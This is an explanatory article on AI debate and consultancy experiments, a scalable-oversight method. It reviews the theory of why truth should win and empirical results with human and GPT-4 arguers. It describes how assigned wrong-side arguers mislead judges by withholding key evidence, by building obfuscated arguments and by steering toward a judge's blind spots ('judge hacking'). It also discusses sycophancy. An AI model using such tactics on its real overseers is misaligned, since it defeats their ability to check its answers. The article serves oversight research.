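# Arguing assigned answers in AI debate and consultancy experiments

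## What are debate and consultancy experiments, and why assign a model the wrong answer?

Debate and consultancy experiments test whether a judge can find the correct answer to a question by listening to a better-informed arguer who may be defending a wrong one. In a debate, two language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to write text) defend opposing answers, and the judge picks one. In a consultancy, a single model, the consultant, defends one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it before deciding. The judge may be a person or a weaker language model. Researchers assign each arguer an answer to defend, regardless of which answer it would have given itself. Half of the assigned answers are wrong, and the researchers know which ones, but the judge isn't told.

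### Supervising a system that knows more

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then train the first model, by trial and error, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

In this process, only the people scoring the outputs check whether they are true. If the scorers cannot tell, the training will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They point to sycophancy, some models' habit of agreeing with whatever their user seems to think, as an early case.

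How serious this problem is depends on the task. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot do others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a robot's backflip. On still harder questions, even an explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to spot. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the speaker observed that AI progress does not raise the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, and expected RLHF to start failing for that reason. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) gave the example of asking a model to propose drug molecules for a new disease. The model might do this better than any human, but an answer is close to useless if nobody can tell whether it is reliable.

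Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably check a more capable system, usually with help from AI. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as one such method in 2018. Debate is a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most useful true information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, for which they gave theoretical arguments. If a question concerns material too large to show a person, such as an enormous photograph or the whole internet, the agents can reveal small pieces of it as they argue. In their first experiment, which used no language, the agents revealed single pixels of an image to a simple classifier.

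In the next experiments, humans played the role of the AI debaters. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between humans in 2020, mostly on counterintuitive physics problems. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on reading questions, with judges who could look at the source text for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues then hid the text from the judge, who could ask questions and extend the debate for as long as they wanted. In June 2023 they added consultancy as a comparison, to find out how much the opponent contributed. Later studies also hid the text from the judge. One of them, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained its debaters, where earlier work had prompted them.

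### One question, argued twice

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long texts. Debate researchers mostly use its science fiction stories, which average about 27,700 characters. They also keep only hard questions. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. Of the four answers, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers had most often marked as the best distractor. A judge who has not read the story can do little more than guess at first. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

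One of the stories is "The Cool War", in which a Russian spy named Pashkov and an American colonel undergo surgery to look like each other. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to two Cubans. Answer A, the correct one, is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Michael and colleagues ran this question both as a debate and as a consultancy, with people in all the roles. They chose to print this pair because the debate succeeded and the consultancy failed, so it doesn't show how often debates succeed or consultancies fail, but it illustrates well how the two formats work.

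Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could be sure of the wording. Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's, then took turns. Debater A quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested with a cache of arms and were blaming "a fat little Russian". Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, just before the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B and asked A whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov. A quoted a line in which Pashkov gives his size for a hospital gown as short and fat. The judge moved to 60% for A and asked both debaters for more context. A then quoted Pashkov leaving an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car, and pointed out that all this happens after the sale.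 B could answer only with more of the sale scene. The judge ended the debate at 99% for A.

In the consultancy, the consultant defended B. The rules doubled the length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate. The consultant opened with much the same case that debater B had made. The judge was suspicious, stayed at or near 50% for most of the session, and at one point asked what a dishonest arguer would use to support A. The consultant conceded that the Cubans get caught with the arms, but called the case for A a tough sell and never quoted the planted invoice or the complaint about being framed. The judge also asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. After eleven speeches from the consultant, the judge settled on 60% for B, the wrong answer, remarking that evidence might still be hidden. The consultant had every reason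 to leave out the passage that would have corrected the judge.

The scoring gave the consultant that reason. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the true answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge extended the session. A judge who ended at 40% on the true answer scored −1.32 before the deduction, worse than the −1 for staying at 50%. An arguer's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge placed on the arguer's own answer, true or false. Debater B, whose answer the judge left at 1%, scored about −6.6. An arguer could gain from honesty only if it moved the judge toward the arguer's answer.

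### The same game with language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as the debaters and consultants. Each debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds, and each could use up to 150 words. A consultant got up to 300 words a round, so either kind of transcript contained at most 900 words of argument. The researchers advised debaters to give the judge enough context in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second, and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. Debaters planned in a scratchpad that no other participant saw. After the last round, the judge read the transcript and chose an answer. When the judge was a model, the researchers ran each judgment twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because model judges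 tend to favour whichever answer appears in a particular position.

When a debater marks a passage as a quotation, the quote tool searches the story for the same string, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quotation verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. The judge's instructions emphasize distrusting anything unverified because, under an earlier and laxer set, the model judge accepted fake quotations as readily as real ones. The tool checks only wording, so a debater can still quote a real sentence out of context or leave out the one that matters, as the consultant did with the invoice. But Khan and colleagues note that without any check, a debater assigned the wrong answer could invent an alternative story and the judge would have no way to find out.

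Hiding a text from the judge, which researchers call information asymmetry, is a rather artificial way of making the judge weaker. It also has a limit, as Bowman pointed out, because a long enough debate would end up quoting the whole story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that future systems will also differ from their supervisors in reasoning and knowledge. So they added tasks in mathematics, logic, science and image reading, where the judge sees everything the arguers see. On the text tasks, three of their four judges were less capable models than the arguers, and the fourth was the same model as the arguers. The fourth was the only judge on the image tasks because the others couldn't read images.

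What the participants know about each other affects how any of the results should be interpreted, including those from the experiments of Khan and colleagues.

| Participant | Sees the story | What the instructions say about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Yes | Another debater defends the other answer; a judge who cannot see the story decides the winner |
| Consultant | Yes | A judge who cannot see the story will ask follow-up questions |
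| Judge in a debate | No | Two participants are arguing over which answer is correct |
| Judge in a consultancy | No | The consultant is arguing for "the correct or incorrect answer" |

No arguer is told whether its answer is true, though it has the story and may well work that out. Papers often call the two debaters "honest" and "dishonest", but these labels describe the assigned sides, not the debaters' intentions, so "correct-side" and "wrong-side" are safer. The instructions for consultants, and for debates in which the judge asks questions, include the reminder that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The instructions for ordinary debates leave it out.

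Khan and colleagues tried giving the wrong-side debater extra help, such as tips on deception, and advise against it. Models trained with RLHF tend to concede when they learn that they are defending a falsehood. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would always be right, and we would learn nothing from the experiment about cases where nobody knows the answer in advance. Different instructions might also produce differences in style that reveal which side is wrong. Both debaters therefore get the same text apart from the answer they must defend. The risk of concession is also a reason to use QuALITY. Its long stories usually offer some quotations for either side, whereas in many other datasets a model assigned a wrong answer often cannot build a case and admits it.

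### Why not let the model choose?

In the 2018 proposal, the agents picked their own answers and could pick the same one. Michael and colleagues changed this so that every debate would contain exactly one true and one false answer. They wanted to test whether a judge could tell the two apart, so they needed competent arguments for answers they knew to be false. A capable model choosing freely would mostly choose the true answer, so the judge would do well by agreeing with it, and the experimenter would learn little about what happens when the model is wrong.

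Random assignment also gives each answer a 50% chance of being the one the consultant defends, so the recommendation itself tells the judge nothing about which answer is right. The judge can learn only from what the consultant says or leaves out. This matches the judge's starting position in debate, where one of the two answers is always right and the judge has no initial reason to prefer either.

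Consultancy also resembles training with RLHF, in which a person evaluates a single system that knows more than they do, with no opponent to contradict it. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of that arrangement. A model trained with RLHF might gradually come to defend falsehoods because they please its raters, whereas a consultant assigned the wrong answer is instructed to defend it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that real assistants are right more than half the time on many questions, and Kenton and colleagues add that the 50/50 assignment probably makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. If debate does better than consultancy, that shows only that an opponent helps when the adviser is wrong half the time.

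An audience member at Bowman's talk raised the more basic objection that people looking for the truth do not usually ask someone to defend a position they reject. In peer review, for instance, an author argues for a claim they believe, and a reviewer looks for holes. Bowman replied that peer review works because we can generally trust people to believe what they say they want to argue for. He did not want to assume the same of a language model, which might choose a side other than the one its evidence best supports. A criminal trial seemed to him a closer comparison, because everyone's motives in a trial are somewhat suspect. He did see room to give models more say in what they defend, particularly on open-ended questions. Researchers have since tested versions, called open debate and open consultancy, in which the model chooses its side.

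### Scoring the judge

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final answer is correct. For consultancy, the researchers calculate it separately for consultants arguing the correct answer and those arguing the wrong one, then average the two. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The judge is then correct in 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, so the accuracy is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 65%. A judge who always defers to the consultant is correct in all of the first group and none of the second, so the accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

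In general, if the judge accepts right answers at a rate *c* and wrong ones at a rate *w*, accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *w*)/2, or 1/2 + (*c* − *w*)/2, so it depends only on the gap between the two rates. If a consultant becomes more persuasive and both rates rise by the same amount, accuracy doesn't change. A suspicious judge who accepts 50% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones scores the same 65% as the trusting judge above, though the trusting judge accepts three times as many wrong answers. The two rates are therefore worth checking separately wherever a paper reports them.

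A judge's accuracy, such as 65%, needs to be compared with a floor and a ceiling. The usual floor is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the two answers but no arguments. Khan and colleagues measured 48% for model judges and 60% for human ones, so people could apparently infer a little from the wording alone. The ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who reads the full text, which is below 100% partly because some questions are ambiguous or have a doubtful official answer. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, how sound the official answers were, and estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% from the replies.

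If debate beats consultancy, that shows the opponent is useful, but the judge might have done as well alone. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a clear win over direct answering would be strong evidence for debate, and that matching the score of a judge who has read the text would be stronger still.

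## When should the side with the true answer win, in theory?

In theory, a debater who lies should lose to a competent opponent. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a zero-sum game in 2018, and their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose anything false that the other says.

If the claim holds, an agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, since a lie gives the opponent an easy win. Irving and colleagues hoped that both agents would try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. They did not prove this, and they said that whether the central claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the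 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game only briefly and does not analyse it.

In one example, two agents debate the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob until Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two agents thought mattered most, not a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat her first answer.

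Holding the agents to their opening answers helps the correct side considerably. In the single-pixel experiment, where one agent had to defend a wrong label for an image, the correct side won 88.9% of six-pixel games when its opponent had to name the false label in advance. It won 74.4% when the opponent could choose the false label based on how the game went. Later experiments assign each debater an answer, so the debaters are always committed from the start.

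### What the argument assumes

The debaters have to be about equally skilled, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides removes most of the difference in skill, but the order of speaking can still favor one side. In the six-pixel games without a declared lie, the agent on the correct side won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements as one remedy, and Khan and colleagues later used them.

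The judge must be able to settle the small dispute that the debate ends on, but doesn't need to be able to answer the original question. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and the two debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference. A judge who knows some basic logic might be able to check that inference without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling and left open whether people can do it.

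The prediction also applies to optimal play, in which both sides use the best arguments available, and no real system plays optimally. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal agents would still be honest, sometimes missing an argument but never misleading the judge on purpose. They called this hope "far from a solid argument".

### How a weak judge can settle a huge question

Some support for the central claim comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Here the judge is a fast but limited computer program. Alone, it can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a more powerful agent gives it one piece of evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. An interactive proof is a more general arrangement in which a powerful prover answers a weak verifier's questions and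 tries to convince it.

Debate adds an opponent who can object to the evidence. Each further objection or reply appears to extend the range of questions the judge can settle. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the range includes all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any such problem there is a fast judge under which optimal play produces the right answer.

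They illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small case, Alice claims that there are 32 primes below 128, when there are 31. The judge asks her to split the count, and she says 18 below 64 and 14 from 64 up. The lower figure is right, so the upper one must be too high, and Bob says so. Alice then has to split the upper range, and one of her new figures must again be false. After seven halvings, only one number is left. Alice must claim that 91 is prime, the judge finds that 7 divides it, and she loses. The judge has only done a few additions and checked one number, and doubling the range would add only one more round. If Alice had said 31 at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

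Irving and colleagues stressed that this is only an analogy. In the theorem, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is false, and the judge never errs about a single number. Much of the later theory covers cases where one of these conditions fails.

### Without an opponent

Without Bob, the prime game becomes a consultancy. Alice still claims 32 and still splits the count when asked, but the judge now has to guess which half to pursue. A judge who chose at random each time would reach 91 in one game out of 128. Alice may know where the lie is, but she gains only if the judge accepts 32, so she has no reason to reveal it. The equilibrium argument doesn't apply to a consultancy because no player gains when the false claim fails.

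A classical theorem shows that a verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE with only one untrusted prover, by asking it suitable random questions. But the verifier has to use the inner structure of the computation it is checking. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider this implausible for human judgment, since it would mean reading the "code" that produces the judgment.

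Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what a person can still establish by checking details. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the claim depends on *J* separate requirements. If the organizer checks one requirement at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with a probability of at least 1/*J*, however well the model argues. This works because the organizer decides only by whether enough checks pass, whereas judges in consultancy experiments are free to be persuaded by the model's arguments.

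Because consultancy has no opponent, two consultancies with the same judge accuracy can also give a model very different incentives to tell the truth. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring a format by how much better an arguer scores for defending the true answer than for defending the false one. In a simultaneous debate, the judge's probabilities for the two sides must add up to 1, so judge accuracy determines this difference. In consultancy, the two probabilities can vary separately. If a judge believes a truthful consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the judge is 60% accurate and the difference in log scores is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 is also 60% accurate, but the difference is about 1.10.

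### A flaw that nobody can find

Even with an opponent, the prime game works only because Bob can identify the false half. Li and colleagues observe that finding a flawed step may take far more computation than producing the steps. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had been running debates between people, described this problem in 2020. In what they called an obfuscated argument, a debater reaches a false conclusion through a long chain of plausible steps, and the opponent has no efficient way to find the flawed one. That debater may not know which step is flawed either.

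Suppose Alice's argument depends on all 100 of its steps, and one is wrong. Bob knows the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random finds the flaw 1% of the time. Checking ten different steps raises this to 10%, and checking 50 raises it to 50%. If each step rests on 100 smaller ones, and only one of those 10,000 is wrong, checking one of them at random finds the flaw 0.01% of the time. If Bob could narrow the search to ten of the original 100 steps, checking one of those at random would find the flaw 10% of the time.

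Bob can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but he could say the same about a correct argument of 100 steps, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. If the judge accepts the complaint, long correct arguments lose along with the flawed ones, and if the judge dismisses it, Alice wins with a false conclusion.

Checking every step works only if the judge is extremely reliable. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that each additional check gives the judge another chance to reject a true claim. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps would pass a flawless 100-step argument only about 37% of the time.

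### Rules designed to make lying hard

Slides on debate theory from ICML, a machine-learning conference, list four challenges for the earlier model: human judgment is noisy, it is expensive, real debaters have limited computing power, and lying should be harder than refuting a lie. The 2018 argument assumed that lying is harder, and theorists have since tried to write debate rules that make it so.

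*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, addresses the debaters' limited computing power. It treats a task as a computation that occasionally asks for a human judgment, and gives rules under which a few judgments are enough to catch a false claim. Under these rules, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff, even when it can use only strategies that run within a set time. The method covers only problems where an honest debater can do the necessary work in that time. Li and colleagues note that the method could cut the human judgments needed for a large tree of sub-claims to one, but the debaters would still have to work through the entire tree.

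The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, puts a probability on each part instead of naming the false one. According to Li and colleagues, this avoids obfuscated arguments if the problem has a decomposition stable enough that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. The guarantee is weaker in two ways. It holds on average over a distribution of questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Also, each dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way.

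Li and colleagues cover the same class of problems without those two weaknesses. In each round of their protocol, Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that too few errors would overturn it. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which sub-claims are false. The debate continues on the sub-claim he picked, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge rules on the one that remains.

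Their measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*. When a claim is false, Bob can guarantee himself a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false sub-claim by choosing the probabilities well. Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. Li and colleagues' example is a claim that is true if a majority of the papers in a field support it. The table compares two versions of that claim, for a field of 99 papers, with the 100-step argument.

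| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | *ρ* | Guaranteed chance of a catch, one round | Three such rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps are valid | 1 of 100 | 100 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |

With 66 supporting papers and three rounds, repeating the protocol about 175 times would catch a lie with 95% probability, even though the full tree has about 970,000 end points. If Alice is honest, she wins whatever Bob does, provided she knows the answers to her sub-claims and can find an argument with a low enough *ρ*.

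That proviso excludes many arguments, including some sound ones. If the limit on *ρ* is 4, Alice loses with her 100-step argument even when every step is correct. The rules deal with obfuscated arguments by disqualifying any argument in which a single flaw could go unnoticed. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because an argument that needs a fuzzy human judgment at every step and fails if one of them is wrong deserves suspicion anyway.

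They also prove that a protocol cannot avoid needing many human judgments if it can only ask for them and cannot see how people reach them. Suppose a checker must be right at least 95% of the time about the 100-step argument, whether or not the argument contains a flaw. The checker needs at least 90 judgments, even if it can see the entire argument and an honest Bob helps.

### When the judge's mistakes are predictable

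All of this assumes that the judge's final ruling is correct. Suppose the judge of the prime game believes that 91 is prime. Alice can then claim 32 and win. Even if Bob points to the false half at every step, he will end up at 91, where the judge rules for Alice. The judge can be right about the other 127 numbers and Alice still wins, because she can choose the lie that leads to the mistake.

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris (2026) says that debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's blind spots. Voudouris and colleagues analyze this problem in a 2026 paper. According to a summary of that analysis in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), systematic errors by the judge could let the wrong side win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Researchers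 call it judge hacking when a model learns to win this way during training.

Juries help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. Suppose three jurors each have a 10% chance of taking 91 for a prime. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three learned the same wrong fact, the majority is no more accurate than a single juror. Even with independent errors, a majority does worse than a single juror when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 60% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

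Carro and colleagues tested juries of language models, some of which they had instructed to start from a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate, the judges discussed it with each other. In seven-member panels without diversity, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels with a mix of models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This supports the concern about shared errors. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result from the uniform panels could challenge the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that is rather indirect, because the judges were swaying each other, and those with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more firmly.

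Rhetoric can change people's verdicts even when the evidence stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the evidence, but had left the story's evidence unchanged. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The figure comes from rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. It also doesn't show that the false side has an advantage, since either side could use the same tricks.

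The rules of a debate can also allow for a judge who makes mistakes. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post, Irving assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. His proposed protocol lets the debater attacking a claim tamper with some of the human judgments, so a claim that survives cannot depend on just a few of them. This resembles Li and colleagues' sensitivity limit, but applies to the judge's errors instead of the debater's lies.

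### Debaters also have to learn

A winning strategy is of little use if training doesn't find it. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "exploration guarantees" among debate's requirements, meaning some assurance that training tries enough strategies to find the good ones.

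Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that theory has largely ignored this problem. Earlier work assumed that debaters know how the judge decides, whereas in their model the debaters have to find out. A new question arrives in each round, one debater proposes an answer, the two argue, and the judge delivers a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives over time.

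Under these conditions, making the debaters opponents can do harm. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that adversarial debaters can never learn to answer, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make only a limited number of mistakes. When they cooperate, the second debater still raises objections, but chooses them to lead the judge to the right conclusion. An opponent may help the judge in an experiment with fixed sides and no training, but opposition might still be a poor way to teach the debaters.

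Lechner and colleagues also find that learning through debate is very sensitive to the judge's errors. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, corrupting *k* of those answers need not add many more than *k* mistakes. For debate, they construct problems that take *d* mistakes to learn with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes when the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. These are worst cases, and typical questions may be much easier.

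### What experiments can check

If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, a model assigned to each side in turn should win more often with the true answer. Experimenters can measure this truth advantage directly. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if the honest agent beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to optimal play would become honest. However, an experiment can only test the liars it includes, so an unskilled debater on the wrong side makes the claim look stronger than it is. Carro and colleagues add that debates over fixed, assigned statements measure performance in average cases, whereas the danger Voudouris describes comes from a debater choosing the worst case.

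Experiments can also test whether the opponent has the necessary skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, examines tasks in which the judge can see everything the debaters see. According to Carro and colleagues, it finds that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 14 of the 20 sets of results that Elasky and colleagues broke down, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting a wrong answer. An experimenter who knows where the flaw is can check whether the opponent missed it, or found it but failed to convince the judge.

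Researchers can test the judge's competence separately by asking for rulings on the small disputes that debates end on. These should include disputes chosen by a debater who is trying to win, since a random sample would probably miss an error like the one about 91. Irving and colleagues also proposed asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the judge is still switching sides at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question.

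The hidden-story experiments suit most of these assumptions. Both debaters have the text, and the quote tool settles any dispute about wording. When a claim about the story is false, a passage often disproves it, and an opponent who has read the story can find that passage. An obfuscated argument would require harder material, such as a long derivation with one planted error that the experimenter can locate but the debaters cannot.

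## How well can people and models argue for an answer they know is wrong?

Skilled people arguing without an opponent can convince a judge of a wrong answer about 40% of the time. Language models were much worse at this in 2023, partly because their training had made them reluctant to defend falsehoods. Several newer models are about as persuasive when they argue for a false claim as when they argue against it. But at least one model mostly refuses to argue for false claims, and another is much less persuasive when told to say only accurate things.

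### Early debates that didn't help

The first studies of debate on the QuALITY stories found no benefit from the arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers. Each writer had the whole story and could use up to 500 characters, plus one to three quotations. The researchers didn't tell the writers which answers were correct, though a careful reader could usually tell. Since wrong answers are harder to defend, they paid a writer 50 cents each time a judge chose the writer's answer if it was wrong, and 10 cents if it was correct.

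The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and had also been rated the best distractor by careful ones. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw the writers' quotations, and 71.7% when they saw both the quotations and the arguments, so the quotations seem to have helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy.

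One possible reason was that each writer had worked alone, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They also gave judges five minutes per decision and let them abstain. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Those who also saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers rewarded abstention more heavily, the gap in wrong answers nearly disappeared (13.7% without arguments, 13.3% with them). None of these differences was statistically significant.

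These results don't mean that the two sides argued equally well. Two people rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments out of 10 and gave higher marks to those supporting the correct answer, although both groups averaged above 7. The judges could also search the story themselves, so they had evidence that didn't depend on either writer. Of 91 judges who answered a survey after the one-turn study, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

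In the one-turn study, judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. Each extra quotation added 4.2 points. Arguments for correct and wrong answers were about equally long, so judges could not use length to tell which answer was correct.

### Skilled debaters, with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues removed the judge's access to the story and recruited better arguers. Nineteen people took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The researchers also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, as a debater and a consultant, but all the judges were human.

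| Arguer | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When humans argued, having an opponent raised accuracy by ten points and shortened the sessions by about a third. The accuracy difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The comparison was also somewhat untidy, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project and the participants changed over the months.

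A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. On average, judges beat that score only in the debates between people. In the other three settings, the information they gained didn't make up for the time they spent and their confident mistakes.

Consultants gave the judge more direct evidence than debaters did, with 402 characters of new quotation per round versus 362. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's claim without a quotation to support it. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when the opponent has had a chance to refute it and hasn't.

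Human consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If the two assignments were evenly split, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted the correct answer in roughly 88% of sessions where the consultant argued for it. So judges accepted correct answers much more often than wrong ones, even with no opponent to challenge the consultant. But judges who are deceived that often by consultants arguing for wrong answers aren't supervising them very well.

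With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the correct one (74%). Michael and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 often gave itself away when defending a wrong answer, either by lying clumsily or by supplying good evidence for the other answer when the judge asked. When it defended the correct answer, it never gave such a clear signal, so the judge could remain in doubt until the end.

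GPT-4 was also a poor advocate generally. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 26% of what it quoted in consultancies was repeated, compared with 2% for human consultants. In debates, judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other side's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. Debate may have shown no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4 because its debaters did little to answer each other's points and its consultants lied too poorly for judges to have much need of an opponent.

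Consultancy worked better with GPT-4 than with human consultants because GPT-4 was worse at deceiving people, so GPT-4's 80% in consultancy is less reassuring than it looks. Judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers 61 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, while the difference for human consultants was about 48 points.

### Leaving out the evidence

Michael and colleagues read every session between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer, about 25 consultancies and 24 debates, and labelled what went wrong. One session could have several problems.

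| Problem | Failed consultancies | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a wrong-side consultant | 52% | Does not apply |
| Correct side failed to present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the correct side | 20% | 38% |
| Wrong side exploited the judge's mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 8% | 25% |
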